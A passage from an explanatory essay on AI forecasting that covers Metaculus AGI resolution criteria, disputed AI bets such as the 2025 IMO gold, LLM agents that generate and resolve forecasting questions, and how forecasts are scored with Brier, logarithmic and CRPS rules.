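Some people worry instead that the criteria are too weak. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* suspects that a rigid model, unable to give itself new abilities, could meet all the conditions. The market put a 76% chance on the system that meets them not deserving the name AGI, though it was tiny and used play money.

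Developers can also resolve the stricter question with a confident, credible statement that their system meets the criteria. Brockman's remark about Astra wouldn't qualify, because he was talking about AGI in general, not model cars. If nobody demonstrates such a system or makes such a statement, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote.

### Do forecasters read the small print?

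It is unclear how many forecasters base their forecasts on the resolution conditions and how many on the title. The weaker question's title has also changed. Its Metaculus web address still contains an earlier wording, about the first "artificial general intelligence system", so early forecasters saw a more ambitious title than later ones did.

Some people do read the conditions. One trader in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system requirement. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, mentions the four conditions when it cites Metaculus on AGI, so its readers know that the date applies to a particular definition of AGI.

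The forecasts suggest that many others also answer a question's title rather than its conditions. Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer is 28.1 months. Counted from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months *before* the median date for the stricter AGI question. Taken literally, these medians mean that forecasters expect a superintelligence before an AI that can hold a two-hour conversation and put together a model car. The same calculation with the figures from October 2025 gives a gap of nearly three years. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for the stricter AGI question, so the two groups may have different views. Still, this order would be strange if the forecasters had been working from the conditions.

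Tricky wording in resolution criteria also annoys people who use the forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

Metaculus's administrators normally decide how a question resolves. Questions that close without an answer are labeled either "Ambiguous", meaning the criteria were clear but nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled", meaning the question was badly specified or assumed something that later stopped being true. Neither kind counts toward anyone's score. This is fair to forecasters who misunderstood a faulty question, but it also gives no credit to those who thought hard about it.

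### When the yardstick changes

Even a carefully written question can become impossible to resolve if it depends on a measure that someone else controls. The survey about AI progress in 2025 that Epoch AI analysed asked what level of risk OpenAI would report for its models in several categories, including persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework and said it would deal with the subject through other policies. This voided the persuasion question because there would be no rating to resolve it. The survey therefore can't show who correctly predicted how much AI's persuasiveness would change that year.

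Benchmarks change too. OSWorld tests whether an AI can operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. In July 2025 its makers replaced it with OSWorld-Verified, a revised version that repaired faulty tasks. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable. A judge resolving a question about the old version can wait for a result that developers may no longer publish, or accept a score on the new version, which changes what people were predicting. If the repairs make the test easier to pass, accepting the new version slightly favors forecasters who expected fast progress.

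Question writers can reduce these problems by naming the version and stating in advance whether a successor counts, but they can't foresee every change, especially over long periods. The "weakly general AI" question can stay open until 1 January 2200, and it already refers to a contest that no longer exists.

### Criteria for someone else's forecast

When a forecaster supplies no criteria, other people sometimes write them. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also written that such an AI would work on its own for days or weeks, and that millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. These descriptions are fairly detailed for a company forecast, but they don't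 specify a test.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, translated the description into three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- run AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory in most fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

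The post sets the cut-off at the start of July 2027, which allows a few months beyond "early 2027". If AIs obviously don't seem capable of "any of these" by then, the forecast has failed. An AI that could automate AI research but not most office jobs would lack one of the three abilities, and this wording doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would have been wrong. However, the post treats automating AI research as the minimum, because the forecast clearly implies it and employees of AI companies should be able to tell whether it has happened. Outsiders may have to wait longer to find out if a company doesn't release its strongest systems.

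The author also had to guess the probability Anthropic had in mind. Its statements range from "we expect", which sounds like more than 50%, to "could", which might mean 25%. The author settles on about 50%, and puts their own estimate at 6%. At 50%, a miss would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgment, though the author insists that the company should admit it.

Waiting until July 2027 to check the forecast would leave little time to act if it is right, so the post sets earlier checkpoints by working backward from powerful AI in March 2027. Its timeline is that of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, compressed to 60% of its length. On this timeline, research engineers at an AI company should be working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September. By December 2026, AIs should be doing virtually all of the research engineering.

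These checkpoints are useful because people can check them before the main forecast resolves. But Anthropic never agreed to them. They also depend on progress being fairly smooth, so a forecast of a sudden breakthrough early in 2027 could prove right even if every checkpoint were missed. As an outsider, the author can do little more than invite correction from anyone who thinks the criteria misstate the prediction.

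### Language models that write and judge questions

All this takes a lot of human work, and language models can now do much of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) describes a system built at the forecasting company FutureSearch. AI agents with web access draft rough questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and further agents add precise criteria. Other agents then rate whether each question is worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. The system keeps only questions with the top rating on all three. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after this filter and the removal of duplicates.

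To resolve the questions a few months later, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro each looked up the answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The system resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled 5.

A human forecaster then resolved a random 100 of them by hand and found four mistakes: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. The paper reports this as an error rate of 4.9%, because its method adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the sample, giving 5/102. Three questions in the sample should have been annulled, which by the same method gives a rate of 3.9%. For one of the three, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and for the other two, the named source never published the figure.

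Bosse and colleagues compare the 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their questions are at least as good. A hundred questions are too few to be sure of that, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. Expert forecasters who read a separate batch of 149 questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The comparison also favours their machine-generated questions because these all closed within about three months, whereas many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for their sources to disappear. None of the twelve topic groups was about AI capabilities.

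The agents still save considerable time, since the human checker needed 13 minutes per question and would have taken about 325 hours to check all 1,499. But without intervention, the Gemini agents would have annulled no questions, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. This would matter for AI predictions. Such an agent might read Brockman's remark in September 2026 and close a question about AGI the same day.

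## Disputes over who won AI bets and markets

People who bet on AI often notice gaps in their terms only when one of them claims to have won. The terms may not specify the test conditions, or they may make one of the bettors the judge. Sometimes a company announces a result that outsiders cannot reproduce, or the source meant to settle the bet changes its method. A bet about a mathematics contest for teenagers raised several of these problems, even though the loser conceded.

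### The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, were debating how abruptly AI would progress. They wanted a disagreement that events would settle soon, and found one in whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO gives school students three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, and about 8% of contestants win gold.

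Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold at 8%, up from the 4% he had given before looking through old IMO papers. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", double the figure on Metaculus at the time. They bet no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", because his probability was twice Christiano's and one bit stands for one doubling. If none did, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

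Christiano and Yudkowsky had predicted slightly different things. Christiano used the conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold under contest rules, so he meant an AI that existed before the contest. The Grand Challenge also required the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". An AI built in October 2025 and tested on that July's problems could have satisfied Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's.

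The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve "yes" if either Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader wanted to try OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 problems and thought that a gold there would settle their bet, at least in spirit, if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. Another objected that o3-mini didn't exist before the 2024 contest. Christiano agreed in the market's comments and said he would now judge by the 2025 contest alone.

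He also set out in detail what would make him concede:

- The AI had to solve enough problems completely to reach the gold cut-off, with no partial credit.
- It had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. If a company wouldn't say how long its system ran, and the design seemed to benefit from enormous computing power, he would assume that it took too long.
- Before 15 July 2025, the company had to have written the software, built the computers and chosen the settings.
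- The AI could generate many proofs and pick one, but the company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- The company could grade its own proofs, as long as its conclusion looked defensible.

With these rules posted, the market stood at 45%.

### Two gold medals and three kinds of grading

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard with 28 points, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the computation took two to three days. In July 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-level scores from language models that worked in ordinary mathematical English.

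| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Monday 21 July | Saturday 19 July |
| Problems solved | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Graders | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medalists, who had to agree |
| Stated time | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two 4.5-hour sessions |
| Stated help | A collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints | No tools or internet |

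The gold cut-off was exactly 35, so one lost point would have meant silver, which made the choice of graders important. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming DeepMind's score. OpenAI had no arrangement for the IMO to confirm its score. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI declined the IMO's invitation to a version of the contest in a formal language, and that the IMO never mentioned an option in ordinary language.

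Some people close to the contest dispute that any of the grading was official. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and confer with each other to keep marks consistent. sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Dolinar's statement and these complaints could both be accurate, since the IMO may have confirmed the proofs without putting them through the grading process used for students.

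The proofs are probably correct. Both companies published them, and a reader in the coordinator's thread who went through three of the five problems expected full marks for both. OpenAI's proofs were complete, though written in a strange, clipped style.

It is much harder to check how the systems produced their solutions. DeepMind notes on its page that the IMO's review did not cover its system or process. According to The Sizzle, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the methods, the computing power used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, complains that neither company gave substantial information about how it designed and trained its system. DeepMind's official graders knew little more about these points than the graders OpenAI hired.

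The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated how contest conditions affect results by imagining a team leader who bends the rules for students. The leader could give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in an easier form, or submit only the best of six answers. If the team did badly, the leader could withdraw it without telling anyone. A team that might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could then win gold. Tao declined to comment on results from any company that had not disclosed its method before the contest.

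This is a good reason not to rank the two companies against each other or against the students, but a weaker reason to reject the bet, because Christiano had already said he would accept a company's word within limits. He confirmed the result, and the Manifold market resolved as "yes". His verdict is more convincing than Yudkowsky's would have been, since Christiano was the one losing credit. The disagreement about the deadline did not matter, because both companies had tested their systems in time for either version.

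Christiano had also made a second forecast, which people rarely mention. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the contests, normally problem 6. Neither company solved problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind did solve problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano had specified in 2022 that problem 3 would count instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and DeepMind had failed problem 3. Under his terms, the less likely of his two events did not happen.

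The problems on the 2025 IMO exam were also unusually uneven in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a US team coach's ratings, which range from 5 to 50 for these problems. The AIs solved the five problems rated 25 or lower but not the sixth, rated 50. In May, DeepMind's model had already solved a US contest problem rated 30, so Epoch concludes that the medals mainly showed an improvement in reliability. That is a fair conclusion for someone who was following AI in the spring of 2025, but the gold was still a large surprise for someone who gave it an 8% chance in 2022. Christiano said shortly before the contest that progress had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

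### A "hit" at 16%

AI Forecast Ledger lists the gold medal as a hit for Yudkowsky. Its page presents the claim as a prediction that an AI built before the contest "earns a gold medal" by 2025, but Yudkowsky never predicted that. He gave it a 16% chance, or odds of about five to one against, and said during the original debate that it was hard to find anything surprising to which he would give 75%.

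Yudkowsky deserves credit for being less wrong than Christiano, but a ledger that marks forecasts only right or wrong can't record that. If the AIs had lost one more point, the same ledger could have marked his forecast as a miss, even though he expected them to fail. Without this entry, the ledger's score would be zero out of four.

Better terms would have stated the deadline in one sentence that both men accepted, and specified who would grade the proofs and what a company had to disclose. They could also have required companies to register an attempt before seeing the problems, which would have exposed any unreported failures. A separate wager, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, did some of this. The bettors agreed that a closed-source AI would count and named a third person to settle any disagreement.

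### The same medal on real-money markets

On Polymarket, where people trade with real money, a "yes" share pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Its market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* had 929 traders and about $1 million in trades, the last of which priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent. On Manifold, traders who bet "yes" on what looked like the same event had won.

Under the market's rules, it would resolve as "yes" if any AI won a gold medal, but two named sources had to confirm this: the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a competition funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. Both required developers to share their AI publicly. DeepMind and OpenAI had used unreleased models, so neither could win those prizes however well its model did. A trader who read only the title and bought "yes" on the weekend of OpenAI's announcement would have lost almost all the money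 they spent.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the same two organizations. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, instead accepted a result if reliable publications reported it within a month of the contest. Averaging the prices on all these markets to estimate the chance of an AI gold would have combined the probabilities of different events.

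Polymarket could have fixed this by naming the IMO or a major newspaper as a source, or by putting the open-source condition in the title. It did neither in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, which lists the same two sources. "Yes" traded at 82 cents at one point, so either traders expected an open model to win or some had again read only the title.

A different dispute on Manifold concerned the market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was publicly available before the contest, but it fell well short of gold in an independent test soon afterwards. Researchers then got it to solve five problems by adding their own prompts and checking steps. In some runs, they also added a hint, such as a suggestion to use induction. The model was old enough to qualify, but the researchers had written the prompts after the problems became public. The market's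 creator refused to count this result, but offered to pay "yes" bettors double their lost winnings if exactly the same prompts also earned gold or nearly so in 2026. A rule that the prompts had to exist before the contest would have been simpler.

### Which company has the best model?

Polymarket also runs monthly markets on which company has the best AI model. In 2025 it settled them using rankings from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. People tend to prefer long answers with neat formatting, so LMArena also calculates a ranking that corrects for style. During 2025 LMArena made the corrected ranking its default, but Polymarket's rules kept using the uncorrected one.

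The difference between the rankings mattered in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 took first place in the default ranking, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed ahead in the one Polymarket used to settle the market. Polymarket's rules clearly specified which ranking to use, so the outcome was easy to decide. Traders could still reasonably ask why a market about the "best" model used a ranking that favored longer and more attractively formatted answers.

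Critics had already challenged the leaderboard itself. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation. The released version ranked far lower, and LMArena tightened its policy. Researchers led by a group at Cohere, a rival AI company, then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score makes a company's model look better than it is, a problem that Christiano's rule against a hundred attempts was meant to prevent. The rules of a market that depends on such a leaderboard should specify the exact ranking, the hour at which it will be read, and what happens if the method changes before then.

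### An image bet won twice

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that AI image generators would be able to follow complicated instructions within three years. They chose five prompts, including one for a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key. For Alexander to win, an AI had to get at least three of the five scenes right, with ten tries at each, by 1 June 2025. Surge AI, which supplies AI training data, gives the stake as $3,000, but Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives it as $100.

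Three months later Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. He counted three prompts as successes: a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer holding a basketball. Google did not let Imagen draw people for this test, so the prompts used robots instead of humans. Readers objected to the substitution and to details in the pictures. Surge also disagreed that he had won.

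The terms didn't say who would judge or how exact a picture had to be, and Alexander had a stake in the answer. In practice, Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, became the referee. In *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), Metaculus asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" in 2023. The community forecast a 90% chance, but the question resolved as "no". In January 2024 Surge tested two newer models and reported the result in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*.

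By late 2024 Alexander had probably won. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found that the model got four of the five scenes right with only four tries at each, failing only the one with the raven. But this was one reader's test, and nobody treated it as final. Images from OpenAI's GPT-4o settled the bet in 2025. Alexander dates the definitive success to June, which could put it after the bet's June 1 deadline, but OpenAI had released the image generator in March.

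Alexander won the bet with little time to spare, but his original forecast was bolder. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* he quotes himself from 2022 expecting such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research", which was wrong by more than two years by Surge's standard. A named judge, a rule against changing the prompts and a few example pictures marked as passes or failures would have prevented most of the argument.

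### The professor who marks the exam

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labor economics midterm, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would earn A's on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Under the terms Caplan describes in *AI bet*, Barnett chooses the AI, the AI takes each exam once, and Caplan grades it as he would a student.

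GPT-4 came out about three months later and scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan reports this with "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on the blog post with the exam and its answers, but friends who knew the field told him that it had no new training data. Barnett graded the exam separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, but was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

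Caplan then tried a new exam from autumn 2023, which could not have been in the training data. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, where an A started at about 50. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized the answers. It does not formally settle the bet, which requires five A's out of six and lets Barnett wait for a much better AI before asking for the final test.

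Caplan sets the exams, decides the grade boundaries and marks the answers, even though he has a stake in the result. He seems to have done so honestly, since he announced the results that went against him. But a less honest professor could write questions that AIs tend to get wrong or raise the boundary for an A. The bettors could have avoided relying on his honesty by mixing the AI's answers with those of real students and having someone else mark them all without knowing which were which.

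### Kapor, Kurzweil and a two-hour conversation

The first bet on the Long Bets registry also concerns 2029. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by then. Each put up $10,000 for charity, and they wrote detailed rules for the test.

Three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The people try to show they are human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is a person. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. The second condition stops a computer from winning merely because the judges call everyone human.

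The bet was still open in late 2026. AI Forecast Ledger rates a forecast that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 as "on track", which is reasonable but is not a result. Judges in the 2025 experiment with GPT-4.5 had only five minutes for each conversation. Two hours gives a determined judge far more chances to find a contradiction or an odd gap in a life story.

Kurzweil could also lose because nobody enters a suitable system. AI companies mostly train their chatbots to say that they are AIs, so someone would have to prepare one to pretend to be human throughout the interviews. Holding the test on a fixed date each year, with money set aside to enter the best available model, would reduce this risk.

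### Gary Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. He proposed five tasks, including explaining what is happening in a film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus would lose if AI could do at least three. Musk never accepted, but Metaculus has a question on whether AI will accomplish at least three of the tasks before 2030, and its forecasters have put the chance at 97%. AI could reach that threshold without a robot, since it can fail the cooking task and one other.

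Marcus did find an opponent for a second bet. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Three of the tasks are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human involvement. Even if AI can do the other seven, it must be able to do at least one of these three for Brundage to win.

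That bet is also open, and it could easily end in an argument. Prize committees disagree about what deserves a Pulitzer, and Nobel committees often wait decades to judge a discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether an AI's proof of a famous theorem counts. They would also have to decide how much human help is "little". Marcus and Brundage still have a year to agree on a few examples of what would and wouldn't count, before either knows which answers would win him the bet.

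## How forecasts are scored

The bits in Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet came from a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold by then, so the experts' forecast scores better, by an amount that depends on the scoring rule.

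The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts score (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The superforecasters scored ln 0.023 = −3.77, and the experts scored ln 0.086 = −2.45. A perfect forecast scores 0, and there is no lower limit.

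Both groups did very poorly by the Brier score, and the experts did only slightly better. The experts did much better by the logarithmic score. The difference in Brier scores is small because the groups' probabilities were only 6.3 percentage points apart. The difference in logarithmic scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and the experts gave the event 3.7 times as much probability. Forecasts of 23% and 86% have the same ratio, so their logarithmic scores would also differ by 1.32, but their Brier scores would differ by 0.57 instead of 0.12.

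The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for events that people consider unlikely. If an event has a 5% chance, a forecaster who says 0% will get a better Brier score, on average, than one who says 11%, because 0 is closer to 5. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) makes this point about earthquakes, where a forecast of zero could be disastrous, and adds that the Brier score may suit cases in which overconfidence does less harm. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity if the event happens. Metaculus chose logarithmic scores partly because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences.

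The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes severely. If a forecaster lowers a probability from 1% to 0.1%, the score improves by 0.009 when the event doesn't happen and worsens by 2.3 when it does, so one mistake cancels the gain from about 250 successes. Metaculus therefore doesn't accept yes-or-no forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

### Why honest probabilities score best

A simpler rule would score forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome, so that 80% on something that happens scores 0.8, but this would reward them for exaggerating their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% can expect a score of 0.72, while one who says 5% can expect 0.80.

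The Brier score doesn't. If a forecaster believes that the chance is *q* but states *p*, the Brier score to expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the squared term is zero only if *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating their real belief. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at the maximum, where *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call rules with this property strictly proper.

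The leftover term *q*(1 − *q*) is the Brier score that a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect. It is 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance and 0.25 for a coin toss, so even a flawless forecaster scores badly on questions with a probability near 50%.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic rule to I. J. Good in 1952. Good also guessed in 1959 how long a useful artificial brain would take. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, with the first clear statement of the honesty condition, in 1956.

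### What a hit rate leaves out

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each favors the correct answer on 80 of them. One always gives 55% to the answer they think more likely, another always gives it 80%, and the third always gives it 99%.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Hits | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 55% | 80 | 0.22 | −0.64 |
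| Careful | 80% | 80 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Reckless | 99% | 80 | 0.20 | −0.93 |

Counting hits scores all three the same because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, hit-or-miss scoring can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. The timid forecaster leaned the right way, but with a probability so close to the threshold that it would have been little help to someone deciding how much to spend on precautions.

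The two proper rules also rank these forecasters differently. The reckless forecaster beats the timid one on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic rule, the reckless forecaster would have done better by saying 50% every time. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. Contest organizers should therefore choose the rule before they see the results.

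### Scoring a date or a quantity

The usual way to score a whole distribution is to split it into yes-or-no questions. The forecaster in the first section's table put the chance of a milestone at 10% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, and so on. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the scores are as follows.

| Has it happened by the end of... | Forecast | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
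| 2027 | 10% | No | 0.010 |
| 2028 | 30% | No | 0.090 |
| 2029 | 44% | Yes | 0.314 |
| 2030 | 54% | Yes | 0.212 |
| 2031 | 62% | Yes | 0.144 |
| 2032 | 68% | Yes | 0.102 |

The total is 0.87, and lower is better. Someone who had been certain of 2030 would be wrong only on the 2029 question and score 1, while someone certain of 2032 would score 3. When a forecast gives a single year with certainty, its score is the number of years by which it missed.

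With very fine steps, this sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most *x*, and *y* is the true answer. The term in bold is 1 from the true answer onward and 0 before it. For AI milestones, the scorer has to stop the sum at some point, because a forecaster who gives some chance to "never" would otherwise receive a small penalty every year indefinitely.

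The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the year that occurred. The same forecast gave 14% to 2029, so its logarithmic score is ln 0.14 = −1.97. A second forecast with 14% on 2029 and 86% on 2090 would get the same logarithmic score but a far worse CRPS. Metaculus's staff, discussing their own use of both scores, wrote that the logarithmic score is more appealing in theory but probably adds noise in practice.

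Many people give only a single date. If it is a median, the number of years it misses by is a fair penalty, because stating the true median minimizes the expected miss. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) cites earlier work showing that no such penalty exists for a mode when the dates are exact. A judge could award a point for the right year and nothing otherwise, but that is a hit rate again, so forecasters who publish only their modal year are hard to score.

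### Before the date arrives

Most forecasts of AGI are still open, but a scorer can already test the probability that each forecaster gave to AGI arriving before today.

Suppose one forecaster gave a 40% chance that a milestone would arrive by the end of 2025, and another gave 10%. The milestone did not arrive by then. The first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.9. Their logarithmic scores are −0.51 and −0.11, and their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01. The ratio of 0.9 to 0.6 is 1.5, so the evidence favors the second forecaster by 1.5 to 1.

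That is weak evidence, and a reader who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favor the second by only 60% to 40%. If the milestone had arrived, the evidence would have favored the first forecaster by 4 to 1, which would outweigh three missed deadlines like this one. It would take eight independent misses like this one to favor the second forecaster by more than 20 to 1.

The score also leaves out what the two forecasters believed about later years. The first could have put the remaining 60% on 2027 or on "never", and the score so far would be the same.

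*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) proposes a general method, which is to apply the cut-off to the forecast first and then score what is left. For the CRPS, this means the sum stops at today. In the logarithmic version that Taggart and colleagues use, a forecast scores the logarithm of its probability density at the event's date if the event has happened, and ln(1 − *F*(today)) if it hasn't. Medians can also be scored this way. If a milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, a median of 2027 is already at least two years off, while a median of 2035 has no error yet. However, Taggart and colleagues prove that no penalty can fairly score an average date this way.

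Scoring only the AI milestones that have already arrived would favor forecasters who always predict early arrival. Taggart and colleagues tested this kind of scoring in a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually fail. After four months, about a fifth had failed. The best forecaster scored a CRPS of 0.315 on those products (lower is better), worse than the 0.237 of a rival who had the same information but always predicted failure too soon. When the researchers scored every product, with a proper cut-off at six months, the best forecaster won by 0.232 to 0.275.

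The same problem appears in real data. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus events in August 2024. In 35 cases, the event had already happened but the deadline had not yet passed. Those cases could only be in the data as a "yes", because a question cannot resolve "no" before its deadline. They made up less than 2% of the sample, but including them raised the rate at which events happened, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points. Lehmann proposes leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has resolved, or collecting a distribution over time from the start. Metaculus corrects for the problem in its public track record.

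Scoring only the questions that have resolved can be misleading, especially for AI. By July 2021, seven of 41 Metaculus questions that asked for the date of an AI event had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. Those seven alone suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress, but some events in the full set were late. Forecasters had given five of the 41 questions at least a 75% chance each of resolving by then, and only two of those five had.

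Metaculus guards against a related trick in its own contests. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve early only as "yes", so a forecaster could game the score by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering the forecast toward the end. To prevent this, Metaculus averages the score over the question's whole planned life and scores the days after an early resolution as zero. Its FAQ explains why forecasters who were right may get few points.

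### Better than what?

A Brier score of 0.2 could be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so readers need a benchmark to interpret it. Metaculus publishes two comparative scores, both derived from the logarithmic score.

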